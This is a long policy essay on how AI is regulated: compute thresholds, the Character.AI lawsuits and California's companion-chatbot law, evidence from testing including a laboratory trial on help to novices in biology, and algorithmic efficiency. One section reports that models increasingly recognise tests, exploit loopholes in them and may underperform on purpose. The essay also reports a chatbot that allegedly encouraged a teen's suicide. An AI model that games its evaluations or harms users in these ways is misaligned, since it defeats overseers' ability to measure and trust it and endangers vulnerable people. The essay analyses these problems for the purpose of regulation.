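Researchers found that the computation used for a single academic experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A compute threshold low enough to cover campaigns that spread such content would therefore also cover laboratories, call centres and advertisers. The researchers conclude that simply lowering thresholds would disrupt legitimate work and that governments need other kinds of protection.

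That conclusion needs some care, because the simulations measure the computation used to *run* a model, while the legal thresholds are based on the computation used to *train* it. A fraudster can download a finished model and run it without training anything. The comparison with call centres is therefore a better argument against monitoring everyone's use of chips than against a lower training threshold, which would place duties on the model's developer.

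A lower training threshold has its own problems. The largest text models in the simulations had about 30 billion parameters. Training one on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so California would have to lower its threshold almost fortyfold to cover it, and much further to cover the smaller models. Many more developers would then have to comply, including some small ones. A published safety framework would also do little to stop a criminal who already had a copy of the model.

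The same researchers looked at more than 5,000 language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that the model size needed for competitive test scores had fallen more than tenfold in a year. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which matters for misuse, but they are not always cheaper to train, because developers can train them on more text.

The researchers acknowledge that limits on compute could still hinder harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. Other harms may be better addressed outside the model. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), concludes that in the long run control will depend less on the models than on whatever turns them into harms. To prevent fraud, for example, banks could make better checks before large transfers.

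### Character.AI and its young users

Consumer protection more often deals with companies whose own products hurt their customers. The best-known case is Character.AI, an app where people talk with chatbots modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, launched it in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he had been struggling with his mental health, and the suit alleged that a chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life. Other families also sued, with claims about sexual content, self-harm and violence. The company stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 and, in early 2026, agreed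 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but also described a business that would have been unsustainable even without them.

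SB 53 took effect in January 2026, long after the boy's death, but even if it had been in force, the company would almost certainly have fallen below its compute threshold. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) describes a family of models that the company built itself, the largest of which has 110 billion parameters. By the six-times formula, that model would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, nearly ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

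The same model could more easily have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It would have needed about 15 trillion training tokens, which is plausible for a model of that size. The EU's duties on serious incidents, which can cover a single death, might then have been relevant.

A larger model would not have changed much under California law. Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI, which has trained models above 10^26 operations. Fortune (2026) describes suits over the deaths of a 16-year-old in California and a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, and reports that OpenAI denied responsibility for the first. OpenAI has duties under SB 53 as a frontier developer, but deaths like these would not ordinarily count as critical safety incidents under it.

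California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), is a use-based rule that applies to companies offering such chatbots to people in the state, whatever the size of the model. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025) bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk with users unless the company has a protocol against producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say clearly that it is artificial.

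California's companion chatbot law gives minors additional protection. Companies must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

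These duties address the allegations in Garcia's suit much more directly, but it is impossible to know whether they would have saved her son. He lived in Florida, so a California law might not have covered his chats, although a company might well use the same protocol everywhere. The protections for minors also depend on the company knowing a user's age. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which state attorneys general cited more than 21.6 million American accounts, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. The attorneys general argued that weak age checks had probably led the company to record many other minors as adults.

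SB 243 also leaves much of the product's design alone. In a 2025 analysis, the California Legislature identified emotional manipulation as the problem, but a company can give every required notice and still build a character that makes a lonely teenager want to keep talking. Jain, a critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, objected to Character.AI's own age limit on similar grounds, saying it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because adults can be vulnerable too.

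Ordinary rules against deception and dangerous products applied without an AI statute or a compute threshold. In their notice, the attorneys general said the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious risks. The possible violations they listed included misleading safety claims, exposing minors to sexual and violent content, and chatbots posing as licensed professionals. Kentucky had already sued in January 2026, and in May Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a doctor.

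Product liability can also cover design. Garcia argued for strict liability, under which a company that was not careless may still have to pay for harm from a defective product. A court could then consider whether a safer design was possible, a question SB 243 largely leaves out. But her case settled without a final judgment on how strict liability applies to a chatbot. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects lengthy litigation ahead.

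Under ordinary law, remedies also tend to come late. Garcia sued after her son had died and settled more than a year later. A company can also run out of money. If it files for bankruptcy, private lawsuits against it are generally paused, and claimants must then compete with other creditors for what is left.

The bankruptcy gave the states some leverage. Bot Mutiny reports that they wanted any buyer to accept age checks that do not rely on a user's stated birthday, limits on open-ended chats with minors, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that pose as doctors or therapists. They pointed out that a new owner could reverse the company's restrictions on minors' chats, because those were voluntary. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general moved in November to block the sale because it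 involved sensitive chats.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer that had bid more than $32 million for the platform and planned to keep it running. The company said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer. The court will consider the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026.

### Whether a frontier law gives false comfort

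Governor Newsom warned in his 2024 veto of a false sense of security. Parents might hear that California regulates AI safety and assume someone has checked the chatbot on their child's phone. Legislators might also feel they have dealt with AI and turn to other issues.

Neither Frazier and Reddie nor van der Geest offers evidence about what the public believes, so the first worry remains a guess, though a reasonable one because few people will read the definition of a frontier developer. The names of the laws can make the problem better or worse. The title of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is fairly accurate, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act sounds as though it covers much more than it does.

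There is better evidence on the second worry, and it is mildly reassuring. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier law, two weeks before SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, so the first did not crowd out the second. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, describes state legislatures as working simultaneously on frontier models and on uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California's example shows that a legislature can do both, though one year in one state cannot show that the same will happen elsewhere.

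The danger would be greater if a law on large models replaced the other protections. Congress could, for example, pass disclosure rules for frontier developers and bar the states from regulating AI in other ways. Depending on the ban's wording, a companion chatbot built on a small model could then be exempt from both federal and state rules. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

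## The case for regulating by evaluation

A rule about companion chatbots can reach products that a compute threshold misses, but it doesn't show whether those products work safely. A company may have a protocol for users who mention suicide while its chatbot regularly fails to follow it. Some people therefore want a developer's duties to depend on what its system does when tested. A developer could then face heavy duties for a small model that showed dangerous abilities in tests, and few for a very large one that didn't.

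The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, likewise asks policymakers to prioritize rigorous evidence, meaning evidence from transparent, replicable and sound methods.

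In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticised laws built on training FLOP. Yo Shavit, who in 2023 had proposed a way to check how much compute a training run used, replied that a compute threshold exempts smaller models. Both can be right, because a duty based only on training compute may fit a model badly, but a law based only on test results would have to require tests of every model, including those of small startups, as Transformer also argued. Shavit's reply is a good reason to use compute to choose which models to test, but not to decide what a developer must do once the results are in.

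### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | When it is available | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Whether a system can do something dangerous | During training or later | Catastrophe |
| Propensity test | How often a system behaves badly when it has the chance | Usually before release | Catastrophe and consumers |
| Trial with human users | What people do or suffer with the system, compared with people who lack it | Before release, if there is time | Depends on the outcome measured |
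| Audit | Whether a developer follows a standard | Once the developer has practices to check | Depends on the standard |
| Incident data | What harm has occurred and how often | After release | Mainly consumers |

To test for an ability that matters, such as finding security flaws in software, a tester writes tasks that require it and have answers someone can check. The tester runs the model on each task several times, often with tools such as a code editor, and counts the successes. The score means little without a comparison, so testers often give people the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take on each task and then works out the length of task that a model completes about half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A low score may only mean that the tester gave the model poor instructions or too few tools.

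Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. The tester repeatedly puts the model in a situation where it could behave badly, such as one where cheating is the easiest way to finish a job. The same method works for consumer products. In a hypothetical test, a chatbot responds properly in all 300 simulated conversations in which a user hints at suicide. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent (at 95 percent confidence), by a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. If a million real conversations a year touched on suicide, the chatbot could fail in as many as 10,000 of them.

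A trial with human users measures how a system affects people by randomly giving it to some participants and comparing them with participants who do not have it. The trial can provide evidence about catastrophic risk if it measures success at a dangerous task, or about consumer protection if it measures loneliness after a month with a companion chatbot or money lost to bad financial advice. These trials come closest to answering the question that regulators usually care about, but they are slow and expensive.

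An auditor might check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it tested the version it released, and whether anyone with the authority to delay the release read the results. An audit can expose a company that publishes an impressive safety framework and then ignores it. But an audit won't protect consumers if the standard it uses doesn't mention them.

Incident data are the evidence closest to actual harm, but a regulator also needs figures on use to interpret them, because ten complaints about a product with 1,000 users are much more worrying than ten about a product with 100 million. Both kinds of data are scarce. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Bommasani describes the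 evidence on what people use general-purpose models for as very minimal. The lack of data matters most for consumer protection, where many people suffer similar harms and a regulator could learn from the pattern. For catastrophes, a regulator cannot wait for a pattern and has to rely on near misses and on evidence from before release.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Weapons are the usual example of a danger that regulators should measure before a model is released. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Leading models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but it was much less clear whether an untrained person with access to such a model could do the laboratory work.

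Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous answers, so those filters could not explain a poor result.

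Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is a common research tool, carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples before assessment so that the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which prevented them from choosing a more striking one afterwards.

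That outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. AI did seem to help with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

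A compute figure would not have predicted this result. The participants with AI could use GPT-4.5, one of the few models that Epoch AI lists above 10^26 operations. Its training compute would have been the same whether all of them succeeded or none did. Written tests would have suggested the wrong conclusion. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish.

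This may be because experts usually write the questions in biology tests, in technical language, and the model answers them directly, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to convey in text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

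The trial is only modest reassurance about biological weapons. So few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

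The setting also differed from a real attempt. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and separated steps that a real attempt would have to join together. On the other hand, a determined person could have more than eight weeks and much better AI, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. They consulted funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about the design, but report that funders had no authority over it.

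A regulator who looked only at written tests in 2025 would probably have overestimated how much these models helped novices, while one who looked only at the trial might have concluded that they gave no help, which the data do not establish. A law that ties duties to evaluation therefore needs a way to decide which results count and how much. Public health already has GRADE, a system for rating the strength of studies. Bommasani finds AI policy less mature in this respect and sees no established process for AI scientists to agree on what the evidence means.

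### Late results and limited access

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last laboratory session on 22 August 2025. AI models changed a great deal in that time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Claude models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. The estimated time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours for the older model and about 12 hours for the newer one. Progress on software tasks may not match progress in biology, but a trial that takes most of a year to plan, run and publish will often describe models that people have stopped using.

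Faster tests exist, but outsiders need the developer's help to run the most informative ones. These tests may require a version of the model without its usual safeguards, or records of how staff use it inside the company. The developer can then ask for control over what the outsiders publish.

In one example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had unusually good access to the company and was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

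Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research might help its competitors do the same. However, the redactions prevent readers from checking much of the reasoning. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. METR's agreement at least allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they must take on trust.

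### When a model recognises a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way after release. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that engineers had deliberately written to recognise an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. AI models can pick up a similar ability without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial and the models are good at noticing patterns.

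Bengio and colleagues found that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

Suppose a model attacks a software project during a test. In the same scenario, its successor attacks less often but is more likely to mention that it is being tested. The developer may have trained the successor to behave better, or the successor may have behaved better because it recognised the test. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

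This problem is worst for propensity tests, which depend on the model behaving naturally. It can also affect capability tests if a model deliberately does badly. A trial with human users is probably less vulnerable, because a participant's request for help looks much like anyone else's. Audits of a company's records, and data on incidents after release, largely avoid the problem, which is a good reason for a regulator to use several kinds of evidence.

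### Abilities that outgrow the tests

Even an honest, cooperative model can be hard to measure. If it solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the tester learns that it is good but not how good. The Claude model with the 12-hour estimate had nearly reached this point. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had estimated how long a person would need without timing anyone.

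A legal threshold would be very hard to apply to such a result. If a law imposed duties on models with a time horizon above 24 hours, nobody could confidently tell whether this model was covered. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, or three to four doublings. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. At that rate, the uncertainty equals 14 to 15 months of progress. Compute is less relevant to risk but much easier to measure consistently. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 50 percent error in a compute figure equals about three and a half months of growth.

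METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still concluded that capabilities were getting harder to measure. One reason is that many important kinds of work have no answer that a computer can mark. Newsroom America describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR staff scored the results and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

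Expert judgement of this kind can be good evidence, but it is slow and open to dispute. If a low mark from a few specialists would cost a company months of sales, the company would have strong reason to challenge it in court. It would have less reason if the mark only led to another round of tests. The more uncertain a measurement is, therefore, the less a law should rely on it alone.

### Choosing whom to test

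The novice trial also suggests how few models a regulator could test thoroughly. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours in total, not counting the researchers' work. Hugging Face alone hosts thousands of language models. Nobody could run such a trial on each one, and most of them would not justify even a much cheaper test by outside experts.

A regulator needs an inexpensive way to decide where to start before it has test results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to limit AI development, explains one advantage of using compute in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use, so it is unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident. It could more easily do so with a capability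 threshold, because it may discover what a model can do only after training it. The developer would then have a dangerous model, whose weights someone could steal, before any duty to protect it began.

MIRI accepts that better data and methods can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one. A regulator could partly correct for this by running short automated tests on popular smaller models and looking more closely at any that did unexpectedly well. Such tests would miss some dangerous models but would cost far less than a laboratory trial.

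Compute is the wrong first filter for most consumer harms. A regulator worried about companion chatbots would do better to start with products sold for that purpose, especially those with many young users. The company already knows its product's purpose and can count its accounts. The regulator could then spend most of its testing budget on simulated conversations and complaint records. The first filter can be crude, as long as the expensive tests are used on the products where they are most likely to reveal problems.

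### The unpublished White House framework

Testing doesn't automatically inform the public, as the American government showed in 2026. President Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August, his administration announced that it had finished writing a voluntary framework for evaluating these models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use in testing or the date when companies would start. The White House also would not reveal who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

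Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that large companies had read the government's unpublished AI review framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. Companies that know what the government will test can prepare for it, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that don't know. California's compute threshold is much cruder, but any developer can read the law and work out whether it applies to them.

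The White House still had not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

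The government may still learn a lot from the tests and act on it privately, which could help prevent a catastrophe. But the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good, and evidence from secret methods would not meet Bommasani's standard of transparency and replicability. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on published test questions and criminals could learn from detailed results. The government could withhold that material and still publish which models it tested, which risks it tested for, and what it did when a model performed badly.

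## Whether training compute still tracks capability

A compute threshold is a good first filter only if the most capable models usually exceed it. That was a fairly safe assumption in 2023, when the White House chose 10^26 operations. It is less safe now, because developers have found several ways to improve a model that add little to its training compute.

### What a scaling law predicts

Confidence in compute as a measure of capability came from scaling laws. In early experiments with language models, loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a developer could expect ten times as much compute to reduce loss by about 11 percent. Developers used the extra compute to train larger models, which can store more patterns, on more text. The trend was regular enough that a developer could train several small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one. Jared Kaplan,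 an Anthropic co-founder who helped establish these laws, still considers loss an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the long first run on general text. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of total compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI published in 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind.

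However, a scaling law predicts the effect of adding compute only when a developer keeps the same methods and the same kind of data. Two companies with equal compute may produce models of different quality, and a model trained with 10^26 operations next year may be better than one trained with 10^26 today, but a legal compute threshold treats these models as equivalent.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, called compute thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore ways to improve a model after training.

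Dean Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional the same year, argues that a threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because compute costs money. Ball contrasts them with banks, which generally want to grow even though American law places heavier duties on banks with more capital. His example is a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth as many parameters. The smaller parameter count does not by itself show that the model took less compute to train, since a developer can train a small model on much more text and use just as much compute.

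Ball predicted that if lawmakers raised the threshold as the largest models grew, smaller companies would soon reach the same abilities with models below it. If lawmakers left it at about 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry. The second prediction has not come true so far. Epoch AI's public list had only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, although it may miss undisclosed ones. Ball wanted to stop using compute to decide which models to regulate, but would have accepted reporting requirements for models trained with the most compute.

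### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

If algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, improves by a factor of *g* every year, then:

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *g*^*t*

A common estimate is that training efficiency triples each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^25 after about 2.1 years. The best model a developer could train without crossing a fixed legal threshold would therefore keep improving.

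The newest estimate is much higher. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, counting all stages of training. The author's 80 percent range is a factor of 2 to 50. At the best guess, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 a year later. The same fall would take 3.3 years at the low end of the range and seven months at the high end.

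Estimates based on older data show slower progress in training efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability scale and, by its main method, found an annual factor of about 6, though direct comparisons between models ranged from 2 to 400. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the trends were combined, and expected about 20 for the following year.

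| Estimate | Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year, starting from 10^26 | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 3.7 × 10^25 | 2.3 years |
| Common round figure | 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 10^25 | 1 year |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20× | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |
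| MIRI, highest result | 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the minimum compute used to reach each level of capability fell. If the first model to reach a level was inefficient, later models look very efficient by comparison. A commenter in the forum discussion objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people consider inefficient for their size. This is a fair objection to using the figure to measure progress at the best laboratories. It matters less for a compute threshold, because a law can cover an inefficient model and miss an efficient one that matches it a year later.

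None of these figures deserves much confidence. Most leading developers keep their compute secret, and models quickly outgrow the tests needed to compare them over many years. The Epoch AI author points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the improvement over a year would be 5^12, or about 240 million times, which is absurd. He also accepts that one of his earlier estimates may have been far too high, because it assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time.

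Projecting a rate over several years is also risky. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the executive order in October 2023 would need slightly less than 10^23 today. That is about the EU's lower threshold, and it seems unlikely that anyone could train such a model from scratch with so little compute.

One explanation for the high estimates is that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000 times and come mostly from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model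 size and training data. This is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. If it is roughly right, a developer with little compute gains much less from better methods than the yearly averages suggest, and a threshold stays useful for longer.

Better training data is the other likely explanation. Carefully filtered text and text written by stronger models may help small training runs as much as large ones. If so, the threshold would quickly become outdated for all developers.

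### Gains that barely show in the total

Lawmakers could account for better pretraining methods by lowering the threshold every few years. A harder problem, according to Epoch AI's 2025 essay, is that developers now get large improvements from other stages of their work, and nobody has a reliable way to convert the compute used in those stages into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute.

Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to help a model work through problems step by step, seems to improve capability considerably with little additional training compute. GPT-4o answered 48 percent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and solved 50 percent of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. OpenAI's o1, which had reasoning training and thought for longer before answering, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and 95 percent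 on the MATH problems. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI had started from GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. At that ratio, a developer could make a similar improvement to a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and keep the total below 10^26 FLOP.

Figures published in late 2026 support that guess. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan compared those losses with a combined score on many tests. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the comparison, says that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. The later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

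GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. It is one of the three models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 FLOP, while o3 is not on that list. If the estimates are right, a 10^26 threshold would cover GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Still, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so a larger pretraining run helped. Reasoning training added more, about 15 points in o1 and 22 in o3.

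Compute used to answer questions, which none of the thresholds counts, can also make up for less training. Someone can run a model many times on one problem and keep the best answer, or let it reason for longer. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute while answering. But that extra compute is needed for every question. A model with 70 billion active parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, so a hundred attempts of that length take 1.4 × 10^16. That is trivial for one determined person with one important problem, but a product that makes a hundred attempts at each of a billion questions needs 1.4 × 10^25. Extra compute at this stage therefore probably raises the risk of deliberate misuse more than it changes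 what ordinary customers get.

Distillation also hides compute, because the total for a distilled model usually leaves out the compute used to train its stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities while using about 3 percent as much training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's phi-4 relied on text from a stronger model, and that generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's own pretraining. The EU counts compute used to generate such text, but Biden's order did not. Even a rule that counts it may leave out the compute used to train models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

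Tools add abilities to a model after training. A language model connected to a web browser, a code editor and a place to run programs can do work that it could not do in a chat window. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's model much better at programming with no additional training compute. A regulator would have to test the finished product to see the difference.

Leading models have also improved faster since these methods spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index of test results grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and links the change to reasoning models. The timing matches only roughly, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until that September.

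### Measuring loss instead

Compute matters partly because it lowers loss, so a regulator might do better to measure loss directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes something similar for voluntary limits among AI developers. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, so a limit based on it would not drift as these improve, the way a compute threshold does.

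Data that OpenAI disclosed suggest this could matter a great deal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase, so the change may be smaller for other material. The figures also don't separate the effect of better methods from that of additional compute.

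Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 shows. A developer could also adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Compute has most of the same weaknesses as loss, but it is harder to disguise.

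### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic gave the clearest sign yet that leading models can fall below the American thresholds. In early December 2026, its co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had used much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported the statement alongside Kaplan's article.

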